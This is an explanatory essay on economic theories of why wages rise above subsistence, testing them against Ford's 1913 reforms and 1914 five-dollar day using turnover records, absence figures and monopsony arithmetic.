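# Why wages rise: competition for workers or bargaining and social pressure, tested on Ford's five-dollar day

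## Two old answers to why wages exceed subsistence

Most workers in industrial countries earn far more than a subsistence wage, which is just enough to keep a worker and family alive and the worker able to work, by the standard of the time and place. Economists have long offered two explanations. The first is that employers compete for workers and bid up their pay. The second is that workers bargain together, or that public opinion and the law press employers to share what they earn. The explanations lead to different forecasts about who gains when output per worker grows, and economists now apply both to artificial intelligence (AI). Economists often test them on the Ford Motor Company of Detroit, which in January 1914 roughly doubled the minimum pay of most of its workers, to five dollars a day.

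Adam Smith's chapter on wages in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) contains both explanations. Smith begins with wages as a contract between masters and workmen, whose interests conflict, and expects the masters to win most disputes. Masters were fewer, so they could combine more easily. Parliament had passed many acts against workmen who combined to raise pay and none against masters who combined to lower it. A master could live on his savings for a year or two, while many workmen could not last a week without a job. Smith thought that masters everywhere kept up a "tacit, but constant and uniform combination" not to raise wages. People seldom heard of it because it was the ordinary state of things, and a master who broke it could expect his neighbours to reproach him. Workmen also combined, citing high food prices or their masters' high profits, but Smith thought they very seldom gained by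 it.

Smith argues that a "scarcity of hands" breaks the masters' combination. When employment grows every year, masters who want more men have to outbid one another, and the workmen have no need to combine. Wages depend more on the growth of a country's wealth than on the amount. England was richer than the American colonies, but a common labourer earned two shillings a day in New York and only eighteen pence around London, and food was cheaper in America. China was rich, but its wealth had stopped growing, so labourers bid against one another for work and their pay fell to the minimum.

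### The subsistence theory and how wages escaped it

Smith's minimum was the pay that lets a labourer bring up enough children to replace the parents. Thomas Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), argued that population growth repeatedly pushes wages back towards it. Suppose a country grows enough food to keep seven million people in comfort, and the population rises to seven and a half or eight million before the food supply grows. More labourers now look for work, so pay falls while food prices rise. Couples put off marriage, and the population stops growing. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to hire more workers and plough new land, the food supply catches up with the population, and the cycle starts again.

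Malthus also blamed employers. He wrote that the rich could collude to hold pay down for some time after it should have risen, and that when they finally raised it in a year of scarcity, they presented the raise as an act of compassion. This is a reason to be cautious about any employer's own explanation of a raise, including Henry Ford's.

David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), stated the theory in terms of prices. Labour has a natural price, which keeps the number of labourers constant, and a market price, which depends on supply and demand and tends to return to the natural one. Ricardo made two large concessions. First, in a growing society the market price might stay above the natural price "for an indefinite period", because new capital keeps renewing the demand for workers. Second, the natural price depended on custom, so an English labourer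 who could afford only potatoes and a mud cabin would think his wages below it. The second concession makes the theory hard to test, because if people's idea of the minimum rises after their pay does, almost any steady wage can be counted as subsistence.

As early as 1776, Smith doubted that subsistence set British wages, because wages did not follow the cost of living. Summer pay was higher than winter pay, though families spent more in winter because they needed fuel. In many places money wages had not changed for half a century, while food prices changed from month to month.

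Modern historians can measure the population mechanism directly. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, did so for England between 1250 and 1870. In the simplest version of their model the real wage is

$$W = (1-\alpha)\,A\,(Z/L)^{\alpha}$$

where $A$ is productivity, $Z$ the fixed stock of land, $L$ the number of workers and $\alpha$ the weight of land in production. With $A$ constant, more workers mean lower pay, much as Malthus thought. The plague centuries fit well. Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and real wages rose substantially; then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 England was back almost exactly where it had been in 1300.

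After that the pattern breaks. Productivity, which had not grown before 1600, grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800, and by 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Population responded only weakly to higher incomes. A doubling of real income added 3 to 6 percentage points a decade to population growth, whereas Malthus's unchecked population, which doubles every twenty-five years, grows by about 32 per cent a decade. Wages could therefore stay well above their old level for centuries. Land also mattered less after 1760, because steam power supplied energy that did not depend on fields and forests, so extra people depressed pay less than before.

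This explains how wages could rise above subsistence, but not whether employers bid them up or workers forced them up, because Bouscasse and colleagues assume that employers hire in a competitive market. They call this a strong assumption themselves. Historians have the same dispute over "Engels' Pause", the period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British real wages stagnated. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth. A common alternative explanation is that the owners of capital took most of the gains from new machines.

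Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put more weight on power. The real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820, even though their industry was becoming one of Britain's largest. British workers then had neither a political voice nor the legal right to bargain together. But power looms were also taking over the weavers' work, so their wages fell both because they had little power and because demand for their labour was falling.

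### One small firm

A made-up workshop has ten workers and earns $50 a day after paying for materials. With nine workers it would earn $47. The *average product* of labour is total output divided by the number of workers, here $5. The *marginal product* is the money value of the extra output from one more worker, which is $3 for the tenth worker. The owner pays each worker $2.50, so the wage bill is $25 and the *labour share*, the part of total income that goes to workers, is one half.

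Each worker's *outside option* is what he would get by leaving, whether from another job, self-employment or relief. Say it is $2. Outside options change with circumstances. Smith observed that in years of cheap food, servants often left their masters to work for themselves just when farmers wanted more workers, and so wages frequently rose.

CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees* defines economic *rent* as the benefit a person gets from a choice over and above the next best alternative. A worker who earns $2.50 and could get $2 elsewhere has a rent of 50 cents. Owners can have rents too. The owner in this example keeps $25 a day after wages. If $15 would be enough to keep his capital in the business, the other $10 is rent.

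The average and the marginal product can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new machine lets the ten workers produce $60 worth of goods a day, but nine could now produce $58 worth. The average product has risen to $6 and the marginal product has fallen to $2. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that employers' demand for workers depends on the marginal product, and that automation tends to widen the gap between the two. You therefore can't predict much about pay from a rise in output per head alone.

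### Three claims that people run together

Go back to the workshop before the machine arrived and ask why its pay might rise.

Other employers might bid for workers. As long as a worker adds $3 and costs $2.50, hiring another is profitable. If enough employers notice, their offers raise the outside option towards $3. The bidding stops there because no employer gains by paying a worker more than he adds, so the average product of $5 doesn't affect how high the offers go.

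The owner might also raise pay when no other employer is competing for his workers, because he profits from it. Paying each worker another 50 cents a day costs him $5 a day in total. If workers who value the job turn up more regularly, quit less often and work harder, the shop might earn $57 a day instead of $50, leaving the owner $27 rather than $25. Economists call this an *efficiency wage*, meaning pay above what is needed to fill jobs, because it raises output or lowers other costs. Smith had an early version of this idea too, writing that well-paid workmen are "more active, diligent, and expeditious" than badly paid ones.

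Workers or outsiders might also force the owner to pay more. One worker has little leverage by threatening to leave, because the owner would lose $3 of output but save $2.50 in pay. If all ten stop work, he loses $50 of output and saves only $25. To avoid that, he could pay each of them up to $3.50 before his rent is gone. That is more than competition could bring about in this shop, though at that wage he would rather do without the tenth man. Workers can make such a *collective threat* without a union. *Social pressure* comes from outside the workforce, through public opinion, reformers, norms of fairness, politics and law. Opinion among Smith's masters held wages down, but social pressure can also raise them if an owner with large, visible profits fears a bad name or a new law. When either kind of pressure raises wages, the result is *rent-sharing*, pay that rises with the employer's profits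 beyond what workers could earn elsewhere.

All three end in higher pay, and a single raise can have more than one cause. But they should leave different traces.

| | Employers bid for scarce workers | The employer profits from paying more | Workers or society force the employer to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queues for jobs | Vacancies before the raise, no lasting queue after it | A lasting queue, since pay exceeds what fills the jobs | A lasting queue, for the same reason |
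| Rivals' pay | Rivals raise pay at about the same time, or lose workers | Rivals can stay put unless quitting, absence or slack work costs them as much | Rivals follow if they face the same threat and have profits to share |
| Profits | No gain beyond keeping the jobs filled | Higher than they would have been at the old pay | Lower than at the old pay, unless refusal would have led to stoppages or slowdowns |
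| Timing | When workers are scarce, usually in a boom | When quitting, absence or slack work becomes expensive, even in a slump | When profits are high and workers organise or criticism grows |

Queues of job applicants are the best test of the competitive account, because an employer who raises pay only to fill jobs has no reason to keep raising it once they are full. In one variant, a single firm raises pay because its jobs have become more unpleasant than its rivals' and it must compensate people for taking them. Even then, the queue should not last. Queues still need careful interpretation, since the applicants may be less able than the firm's current workers or may not know how hard the work is.

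Separating an efficiency wage from a forced one is harder. Both produce queues of job applicants. Profits don't distinguish them either, because the right comparison is with what the firm would have earned had it refused the raise, which nobody can observe. Even that comparison would not be enough, since an owner who pays to head off a slowdown also ends up richer than if he had held out. An owner pays an efficiency wage because workers might individually quit or stay at home, and a forced wage because they might act together.

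### Why Ford became the standard test

Efficiency wages are hard to test with ordinary statistics. An employer who could easily see how hard and how well each worker worked would have less reason to pay an efficiency wage, and if the employer cannot see it, economists usually cannot either. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, therefore studied a single company. Ford's raise was so large that the company expected the plan to cost $10 million in 1914, about half of its projected profit. They reasoned that if doubling people's pay did not make them more productive, the far smaller pay gaps between ordinary firms could hardly do so.

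Ford also left unusually good records. The company's archives hold monthly cost books for the Model T, internal letters and the typed recollections of its staff. Trade journalists described the plant in detail, and Henry Ford testified before a federal commission on industrial relations. But the evidence is incomplete. Raff and Summers found detailed counts of departures for only four separate months and suspect the rest are lost. A fire in 1951 destroyed the manuscript records of Michigan's labour department for the period.

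The 1922 book published under Henry Ford's name does little to clarify his motive. It describes wages as "partnership distributions" but also calls the five-dollar day "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". Allan Nevins, who wrote the company's authorised history, saw idealism at work, while the historian Stephen Meyer described a struggle over control of the shop floor. Raff and Summers concluded that the episode strongly supports efficiency-wage theory, though they thought rent-sharing probably played a substantial part.

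Two years later, Raff had changed his emphasis a good deal. His *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988) found efficiency wages an implausible explanation and argued for rent-sharing under the threat of collective action. *The Origins of Fordism* (1991) argues instead that the company raised pay to prevent a massive increase in turnover that mass production would otherwise have caused.

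The same archive has supported opposite conclusions, in one case from the same economist, partly because other things changed around the time of the raise. Ford installed its first moving assembly lines in 1913, and Detroit's economy was weakening by the time the raise took effect. Either could have increased output or reduced the number of men who quit.

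## What Ford did in 1913 and 1914, and what the turnover records show

In 1908 the Ford Motor Company had 450 employees and made 10,607 cars. In 1913 it had about 14,000 employees and made 248,307 cars, all of them Model Ts. Raff and Summers describe the early factory as an assembly shop, where skilled metalworkers shaped uneven parts from outside firms until they fitted. As late as 1910 about two thirds of the workforce were foremen or skilled mechanics. Like such men across American industry, they had a good deal of say over how they worked, and they often hired and fired their own helpers.

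Over the next few years Ford's engineers took most of the skill out of these jobs. They made parts precise enough to need no fitting, bought machine tools that performed a single operation, and brought the work to the men instead of having them walk to it. The first moving assembly lines started in April 1913, and final assembly of the chassis moved to a line in October. At the end of the year most production workers were still not on a line, but the lines increasingly determined how fast everyone else had to supply parts, and a man at a single-purpose machine had little control over his own time.

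*Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014), an article by a curator at The Henry Ford museum, gives the best-known measure of the change, a fall in the time needed to build a Model T from 12½ hours to 93 minutes. Those can only be times for final assembly. If 13,600 people worked nine hours a day for 300 days and made 248,307 cars, each car took nearly 150 hours of work. Most of the labour went into making parts and running the plant.

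Workers could learn most of the new jobs quickly. A Yale engineering student who worked at Ford one summer some years later, when the methods were much the same, estimated that most jobs took five to ten minutes to master. The 1922 book published under Henry Ford's name gives longer times, with 43 per cent of jobs needing a day's training or less, another 36 per cent up to a week, and 15 per cent a month or more. Because training was so short, the company could and did hire men with no factory experience. By 1914 three quarters of its workers were foreign-born, and more than half had recently arrived from unindustrialised parts of southern and eastern Europe. The work was monotonous as well as fast. One labourer said that if he put on nut No. 86 for another 86 days, he would be "Nut No. 86 in the Pontiac bughouse", meaning the asylum.

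Ford was also extremely profitable. The Model T had 96 per cent of the market for cars costing $600 or less. In the five years to March 1913, annual profits averaged 118 per cent of the company's tangible assets. Ford earned $27 million in 1913, or about $2,000 for each worker. A man on the minimum rate earned about $700 in a year of 300 working days, so the company had plenty of rent to share with its workers, whether by choice or because it was forced to.

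### The reforms of October 1913

Until about 1912 Ford's managers had no particular policy for handling workers. John R. Lee, the company's first personnel manager, later admitted that they had thought machines and materials more important and had assumed the men would look after themselves. He changed his mind partly because of a drop-hammer operator whose output suddenly fell, although the man had run the machine for years and it was in good order. The operator's wife was ill, and he was worrying about the medical bills. The company paid his debts, and his output recovered.

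In the summer of 1913 the managers asked Lee to study conditions in the plant, including turnover. He compared Ford with other factories and reported five causes of unrest. Hours were too long and pay was too low. Many men had bad housing or trouble at home. Parts of the plant were dirty or otherwise unpleasant. Foremen and superintendents handled the men unintelligently, which Lee thought was perhaps the most important cause.

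On 1 October the company raised pay by about 15 per cent across the board. Lee recalled that the working day was cut from ten hours to nine as part of the same step. If he was right about the timing, hourly pay rose by closer to 28 per cent. Foremen had been setting pay with almost no supervision, and the plant had sixty-nine different rates. Lee replaced these rates with eight, based on skill and length of service, so that a man could see what he would earn as he improved and would not depend on his foreman's favour.

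Lee also let foremen remove men only from their own departments, and gave the employment office the sole power to dismiss them from the company. George Bundy, Ford's employment manager, explained the procedure in a talk printed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proceedings of Employment Managers' Conference* (1916). The foreman wrote his reasons on a slip and sent the man with it to the employment office. A small committee heard the case and usually tried him out in another department. If he collected several slips, the manager decided whether to find him simpler work or let him go. Such a rule reduces turnover by reducing dismissals, whatever the workers feel about their jobs.

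### The terms of the five-dollar day

Three months later, on 5 January 1914, the company announced a much larger change. From 12 January, the lowest daily pay for workers who qualified would rise from $2.34 for nine hours to $5 for eight. This would raise hourly pay by 140 per cent, from 26 cents to 62½ cents. The news agency UPI (1914) reported the next day that the company also planned to run three shifts instead of two, which would create 4,000 jobs, and that thousands of men were already queuing for them.

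The company called the extra money a share of profits, not a wage. *The Five Dollar Day* (Meyer 1981) describes the five dollars as half wages and half profits, with the "profits" half going only to workers who met the company's standards of efficiency and home life. The exact split depended on a worker's old rate. In the museum's example, a man who had earned $2.30 a day kept that wage and received a bonus of $2.70. By 1916 the lowest wage was 34 cents an hour and the lowest share of profits was 28½ cents an hour. Calling the money a share of profits let the company attach conditions that would have been harder to attach to a wage, and stop paying it if profits fell. At first the company committed to the plan for only one year.

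The minimum age was 22, and younger men qualified only if they were married or supported a mother, brothers or sisters. Ford officials told the *New York Times* that the company had excluded women because they were not, as a rule, heads of families. By 1916 its written rules admitted women who were the sole support of a relative, on the same terms as young men. The company had also added two waiting periods. A man had to live in Detroit for six months before Ford would hire him, then work at Ford for another six months before he could draw a share of profits. Raff and Summers date the second rule to the autumn of 1914, so it cannot have influenced anyone's decision to stay in the first months of the plan.

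A new Sociological Department decided which workers qualified for the five-dollar day. Its investigators visited workers' homes, asked questions and looked at how the family lived. Lee wrote that he started with thirty men and later added about twenty, while Raff and Summers put the number of inspectors at 150. In the museum's account, workers had to abstain from alcohol, while Raff and Summers mention only excessive drinking. In both accounts, the inspectors wanted clean homes and regular saving. They also disapproved of gambling and of families who took in boarders.

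A man who failed the inspection kept his job and his ordinary wage, and the company set his share aside. If he satisfied the investigators within thirty days, he got all of it back. After sixty days he got 75 per cent, and after five months he got 25 per cent, with the rest going to charity. If he had still not satisfied them after six months, the company dismissed him. The company had largely dissolved the department by 1921.

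Not everyone got five dollars at first. Lee reported that 69 per cent of the workforce qualified in the first six months, 87 per cent after a year and about 90 per cent by 1916, and Raff and Summers think his figures leave out men who had not yet served their six months. Henry Ford claimed that all but 1 per cent received the money. If Lee was right, nearly a third of the men were still on their old pay, or little more, for part of 1914. Many of the others got the money late, because the investigators took about three months to assess the whole workforce. Men who passed then received back pay from 12 January, so a man thinking of leaving in February had a lump sum to wait for.

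### What the annual figures count

Laura Owen of DePaul University, in a history of American labour turnover, explains that economists usually measure it as the number of quits, lay-offs and discharges per 100 employees in a year. Some employers in Ford's day counted the people they hired instead. The two methods give the same result only when the workforce stays the same size.

The standard figures for Ford come from the economist Sumner Slichter's 1921 book on factory turnover. Raff and Summers reprint them:

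| Year | Average workforce | Resignations | Lay-offs | Discharges | Total leaving | Labour turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 13,623 | 39,575 | 2,383 | 8,490 | 50,448 | 370% |
| 1914 | 12,115 | 5,199 | 385 | 926 | 6,508 | 54% |
| 1915 | 18,028 | 2,871 | 23 | 27 | 2,931 | 16% |

The parts add up to 6,510 for 1914 and 2,921 for 1915. These sums differ slightly from the printed totals, but not by enough to affect the percentages.

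A rate of 370 per cent was high even for the time, but less unusual than it looks now. Owen found that annual rates above 100 per cent were common in American industry in the early twentieth century, and Slichter thought 200 per cent quite common in Detroit. Owen also points out that high turnover can exist alongside long careers if a minority of jobs keep changing hands. If half of Ford's workers had stayed all year, for example, the other half of the jobs would have changed hands about seven times each. Slichter's table does not show how the departures were spread across jobs.

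Most of the men who left in 1913 chose to leave. Resignations made up 78 per cent of the total, close to the "over seventy percent" that Owen gives for American workers in the 1910s and 1920s. Slichter must have counted the *five-day men* as resignations. This was Ford's term for workers who stayed away for five working days without an excuse, and the company treated them as having quit. Few Ford workers gave notice. Some five-day men may have been ill or may have meant to come back.

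The figures for discharges are less reliable after 1913. Raff and Summers note that the company found ways of getting unwanted men to leave without firing them, so some of the later resignations were probably dismissals. The total number of departures is therefore more reliable than the split between resignations and discharges. The discharge figures still help settle whether Ford fired nearly a thousand workers who stayed away to celebrate Orthodox Christmas soon after the plan began. Newspapers widely reported that it had, but the trade journal *Motor Age* reported that the company had only sent them home for a day. Slichter counted 926 discharges in the whole of 1914, and 166 of those apparently came in March alone, so *Motor Age* was probably right.

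### Fisher's 23 per cent

Boyd Fisher, vice president of a club for Detroit executives, gave a lower turnover figure for 1914 at the same conference where Bundy spoke. He measured turnover by counting hires. In the year to October 1913, he said, Ford hired 54,000 men to maintain an average workforce of 13,000, a turnover of over 400 per cent. In the following year it hired only 7,000 while the average workforce rose to 17,000. Fisher subtracted 4,000 hires for the growth in staff, divided the remaining 3,000 by 13,000, and got 23 per cent.

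Subtracting hires for new jobs is sound practice when there are new jobs. In 1915, Ford hired about 7,000 men, and Lee attributed some 5,000 of those hires to expansion. That fits Slichter's table, in which the average workforce grew by 5,900. But there was no comparable expansion in 1914. Slichter's average fell by 1,500 that year. O. J. Abell, who wrote about the plant for the trade journal *Iron Age*, reported 12,548 workers on 6 October 1913 and 12,645 a year later, a rise of 97.

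Fisher may have taken his 4,000 from the company's announcement, which promised exactly that number of new jobs. UPI published an inflated headcount the same month, reporting that the plan would benefit an "army of 22,000 workers". That figure may have included branches outside Detroit or men whom Ford had not yet hired. At an extra $2.66 a day for 300 days, the company's own budget of $10 million would pay for only about 12,500 men.

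Without the subtraction, Fisher's 7,000 hires come to 54 per cent of a workforce of 13,000. Slichter gives the same percentage for a slightly different twelve months, and 54 per cent is the better figure to use. Fisher also said nine months of profit sharing were "of course" responsible for the whole improvement. But his second year began in October 1913, when Lee's reforms took effect, and its first three months came before anyone had received a share of profits.

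### When the departures fell

Annual figures cannot separate the effects of Lee's reforms from those of the five-dollar day. Nine months of 1913 came before either change, and almost all of 1914 came after both. The four monthly counts that survive are more useful. Raff and Summers took them from Abell and from Henry Ford's testimony to the federal commission:

| Month | Five-day men | Discharges | Quits | Total leaving |
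|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1912 | 3,594 | 176 | 386 | 4,156 |
| March 1913 | 5,156 | 1,276 | 870 | 7,302 |
| October 1913 | 322 | 137 | 326 | 785 |
| March 1914 | 166 | 166 | 115 | 447 |

Monthly departures fell by 89 per cent between March and October 1913. By October, three months before the five-dollar day, about 95 per cent of the fall between March 1913 and March 1914 had already happened. Most of it came from fewer men choosing to leave. The number of five-day men fell most, from over 5,000 to 322. Discharges also fell by nearly nine tenths, as you would expect once foremen could no longer fire people, but they account for only about a sixth of the total fall.

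The counts have several weaknesses. More men left in March 1913 than in an average month that year (about 4,200), so a comparison that starts there exaggerates the improvement. No counts survive for April to September, and departures may have begun to fall before Lee changed anything. The number 166 appears twice in the row for March 1914, which may be a copying error, though a mistake there would hardly change the total. Abell reported elsewhere that discharges had fallen by 90 per cent over the year to that month, which would have left about 128.

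A more serious difficulty is that October may not have been typical. Raff and Summers, citing the historian David Hounshell, write that turnover "appears to have risen sharply again" in November and December. They treat this as strong evidence that Lee's reforms had eased the problem without solving it, and criticise Nevins, the company's authorised historian, for concluding from the October figure that the reforms had been enough. Which reading is right depends largely on the size of the rebound, and Raff and Summers give no numbers for it.

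Fisher's hiring totals give contradictory evidence on whether departures rebounded in November and December 1913. He reports 7,000 hires in the year from October 1913. Combined with Slichter's total for 1914, that leaves room for only about 600 departures a month in November and December, which would mean no rebound. But he also reports 54,000 hires in the year before, which is hard to reconcile with Slichter's total for 1913 unless several thousand men left in those two months or turnover was unusually low in the autumn of 1912. Fisher's figures are probably too rough for this calculation. Lee's reforms may have ended most of the turnover by themselves, or may have brought only a few weeks' relief.

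Popular accounts tend to leave out the October fall in turnover. The Henry Ford museum's caption to *Crowd of Applicants outside Highland Park Plant after Five Dollar Day Announcement* gives turnover as 380 per cent "by late 1913", although the annualized rate in October was about 75 per cent. A page on Ford's own website understates turnover, stating that the company replaced up to 60 per cent of its workers each year. Lee had written that it hired 40 to 60 per cent each month. His range was accurate for March 1913, when departures equalled 54 per cent of the average workforce, but the monthly average that year was nearer 31 per cent.

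The absence figures are even more limited, because Abell gave them for only two days. On 6 October 1913, 1,250 workers (10 per cent) were absent, and on 6 October 1914, 311 (2.5 per cent) were. Writers often quote the 10 per cent as the rate for the whole of 1913, and Raff and Summers infer from it that the plant needed 1,300 or 1,400 stand-ins on an average day, each of them new to the task. The first date was a Monday and the second a Tuesday, which could explain part of the difference if men were more likely to stay away after a Sunday. The 1913 date was also less than a week after Lee's reforms began. Absence was evidently still high then, in a month when few men left for good, but one day's figure cannot show whether it fell later that autumn or only after the raise.

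The company also began to check on absent men. By 1916 the employment office received a list of them every morning and sent someone to find each one. A doctor advised those who were ill, and those without a good excuse had to explain themselves at the office. Lee credited this practice with cutting daily absence to less than half of 1 per cent, apart from epidemics. It probably reduced the number of five-day men too, since the company would find most absent men before the fifth day. Closer supervision, rather than better pay, may therefore explain some of the improvement in both sets of figures.

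Business was already weakening in the region around Detroit by late 1913, and the slump had reached the city itself by late spring 1914. Men are less willing to leave a job when they doubt they can find another, so turnover would have fallen in 1914 even if Ford had done nothing. Raff estimated that this effect might account for up to half of the fall between 1913 and 1914. Half of the fall is 158 percentage points, which would have brought Ford's turnover down from 370 per cent to about 212, roughly what Slichter considered ordinary for Detroit. Lee's reforms, the new pay and the closer supervision would together account for the other half.

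In 1915 Ford's average workforce grew by nearly 6,000, but only 2,931 people left. Its turnover of 16 per cent was less than half the national rate Owen gives for 1928, even though quitting had become much rarer everywhere by then. Jobs were still scarce in Detroit for part of 1915, and relief rolls were at their highest in the twelve months to June that year. By then a new man at Ford also had to stay six months before he could receive five dollars a day.

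## Competition for workers

The departures of 1913 are the best evidence that Ford raised pay because it had to compete for workers. Nearly 40,000 men resigned that year from a workforce that averaged under 14,000. No union told them to leave, and each man decided that he could do at least as well elsewhere.

In the simple supply-and-demand account, Ford's new machinery increased the marginal product of labour, so the company wanted more men than it could hire and keep at $2.34 a day, and it raised pay until it had enough. The January 1914 announcement partly fits this account, because the company promised 4,000 new jobs along with the raise, as you would expect from an employer short of labour.

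Detroit's employers had worried about scarce labour before. According to MotorCities' *Labor Routes*, the city's Board of Commerce asked officials at Ellis Island in 1907 to steer immigrants to Detroit, and the Employers' Association of Detroit advertised for workers in nearly 200 newspapers. These employers evidently needed men, but they tried to increase the supply of labour, which tends to hold pay down, rather than outbid one another.

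Workers also moved easily from job to job. Owen's figures show 101 resignations for every 100 workers at the typical American factory in 1920. Ford had 291 for every 100 in 1913. Raff notes that turnover was high throughout Detroit's car industry, but that Ford's was one and a half times to twice the common rate. A general habit of quitting cannot explain that gap, so something about Ford's jobs, at the wages Ford paid, made men leave faster.

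### Extra pay for unpleasant work

The most obvious possible explanation for Ford's higher pay is that the work was unpleasant. A *compensating differential* is the extra pay a job has to offer because it is less pleasant than the other jobs its workers could get. Suppose two factories both pay $2.34 a day and one installs an assembly line. If the typical worker needs another 50 cents to put up with the line, that factory has to pay $2.84 to keep him. He earns no rent at $2.84, because he is no better off than he would be at the other factory for $2.34, so nobody queues for his job.

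This would explain why turnover was worse at Ford than at firms with older methods, and why Ford raised pay when its neighbours did not. Some men found the work unbearable even at the new pay. Charles Winslow, who had investigated turnover in Detroit for the federal government, described them at the 1916 conference whose proceedings the Bureau of Labor Statistics printed. He said they came from jobs such as measuring ribbon in a shop, found that they could not "stand the gaff", and quit because they would rather earn $12 or $15 a week at the ribbon counter than $30 at Ford. Raff and Summers mention Charles Madison, a skilled mechanic who left Dodge for Ford and then went back, because a day at Ford left him too tired to read seriously or go to a concert.

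Winslow added, however, that not many men left, and resignations did fall by more than 90 percent in two years. One Ford worker, Leslie McDonnell, recalled that you would almost have needed a rifle to separate the average employee from the payroll. Raff and Summers argue that if the five dollars had merely offset worse conditions, some existing workers would have disliked the new terms and quit.

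The raise was also very large for this purpose. Daily pay went up by $2.66 while the working day became an hour shorter. If all of that was compensation, the typical man must have needed more than an extra day's pay to work a day at Ford instead of at another Detroit factory. A few men probably did, including the ones Winslow met. But an employer only has to attract enough workers to fill its jobs, and it can do that without the ones who dislike the work most.

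Any well-paid occupation raises the same question of whether its high pay compensates people for something about the job or comes from barriers that keep others out. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets led economists to ask this by studying doctors' earnings. One way to tell is to count the people who want the job at its current pay but cannot get it.

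### When only some workers would leave

The plain account assumes that a firm paying slightly less than its rivals would soon lose all its workers. In practice some would stay, because moving is expensive, they have friends at the plant, or they don't know what other firms pay. The employer's resulting ability to pay less than the marginal product is called *monopsony power*. Boyd Fisher, the Detroit executive who calculated Ford's turnover at 23 per cent, noticed that workers lacked information about pay elsewhere. He told the 1916 conference that men could more easily see unfair pay within their own department than between their factory and another.

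The amount of this power depends on the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, $e$, which is the percentage by which its workforce would eventually grow if it raised pay by 1 per cent. Take a firm with 100 workers at $2.50 a day and an $e$ of 5. To get one more man it has to raise pay by 0.2 per cent, or half a cent. It must give the half cent to the other 100 men too, which costs 50 cents, so the new man really costs about $3. The firm stops hiring when the next man would add no more than that. In general,

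$$\text{wage} = \text{marginal product} \times \frac{e}{1+e}$$

If $e$ is 5, the wage is five sixths of the marginal product, a *markdown* of 17 per cent. The made-up workshop, which paid $2.50 to men whose marginal product was $3, had this markdown. If workers leave more readily, $e$ is higher and the firm has to pay them closer to their marginal product.

Economists often estimate $e$ from how quit rates respond to pay. A raise helps a firm keep its workers and attract workers from other firms. Since a firm's recruits are largely workers who left other firms, a common shortcut is to assume that the two effects are equally strong and set $e$ at twice the size of the quit elasticity. The quit elasticity is the percentage change in the quit rate when pay rises by 1 per cent.

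Ford's annual figures can illustrate the method. Turnover fell from 370 to 54 per cent as the lowest daily pay for qualified men rose from $2.34 to $5. For changes this large, economists divide the logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln(54/370)}{\ln(5.00/2.34)} = \frac{-1.92}{0.76} \approx -2.5$$

That makes $e$ about 5 and the markdown 17 per cent. But Raff thought the slump might account for up to half of the fall in turnover. If the raise accounts for only the other half, a fall from 370 to 212 per cent, the quit elasticity is about −0.7, $e$ is 1.4 and the markdown is 42 per cent. If instead the slump first cut turnover to 212 per cent and the raise then cut it to 54, the quit elasticity is −1.8.

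| Fall in turnover credited to the raise | Quit elasticity | $e$ | Markdown | Marginal product if $2.34 included this markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370% to 54% | −2.5 | 5.0 | 17% | $2.81 |
| 370% to 212% | −0.7 | 1.4 | 42% | $4.01 |
| 212% to 54% | −1.8 | 3.6 | 22% | $2.99 |

These numbers are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates, because they treat pay as the only other thing that changed. The company had also shortened the working day, and using hourly instead of daily pay changes the first elasticity from −2.5 to −2.2. Foremen had lost the power to dismiss men. Leaving out dismissals and lay-offs barely changes the result, but the company now moved unsatisfactory men to other departments, and some of them would otherwise have resigned. Many workers did not receive five dollars until well into 1914. The starting date matters most. Departures fell from 785 in October 1913 to 447 in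 March 1914, and if the workforce was about the same size in both months, that gives an elasticity of −0.7 before any allowance for the slump.

Even so, the last column of the table shows a difficulty for the competitive account. If Ford had held the monopsony power in any of these rows and lost all of it overnight, competition would have raised pay only to the full marginal product, between $2.81 and $4.01 a day. For competition to raise pay to $5, the marginal product itself would have had to rise. The assembly lines may have raised it, although output per man can grow faster than the marginal product. The higher pay may also have made the men work better, but then Ford was buying better work as well as competing for workers.

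The timing of Ford's raise also fits this explanation poorly. Depew and Sorensen (2013), in *The elasticity of labor supply to the firm over the business cycle*, studied two manufacturing firms between the wars and found that $e$ was lower in recessions than in expansions. Workers are less likely to leave when they have fewer other jobs to go to, so a slump lets an employer pay a smaller share of the marginal product. Business around Detroit was already weakening in January 1914. An employer setting pay in this way had less reason to raise it that month than in the spring of 1913, when far more men were leaving.

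Ford's later treatment of black workers gives some idea of how far the company used any monopsony power it had. In 1940 it employed half of the black men in Detroit but only 14 per cent of the white men. *Making the Effort* (1995) attributes this to other employers' refusal to hire black men, who therefore had to accept the extra effort Ford demanded to earn a family wage. White married men had better options elsewhere. A company that set each man's pay by his chances of leaving would have paid black workers less. Foote, Whatley and Wright (2003), in *Arbitraging a discriminatory labor market*, found virtually no racial difference in pay inside Ford between 1918 and 1947, though they think the company profited in other ways from discrimination elsewhere. Ford may still have had monopsony power over its workforce as a whole, but it did not set these two groups' pay according to their options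 elsewhere.

### The lines at the gate

If an employer raises pay because it is short of workers, it should have unfilled jobs beforehand. This is also true under monopsony, because each additional man willing to work at the going wage brings in more than he is paid. The employer would hire him, so it raises pay only when suitable men stop applying.

Raff and Summers found essentially no evidence that Ford had trouble filling jobs before the raise. They write that by 1913 the line outside its employment office had become a sight for tourists, but the phrase they quote comes from a magazine article of March 1917 and may have been influenced by the more famous crowds that came later. A line in 1913 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Ford had to replace about 170 men every working day, and a few hundred men would have stood outside each morning even if most of them got jobs. The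 number turned away would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have counted. The absence of complaints about vacancies is better evidence than the line that Ford could fill its jobs.

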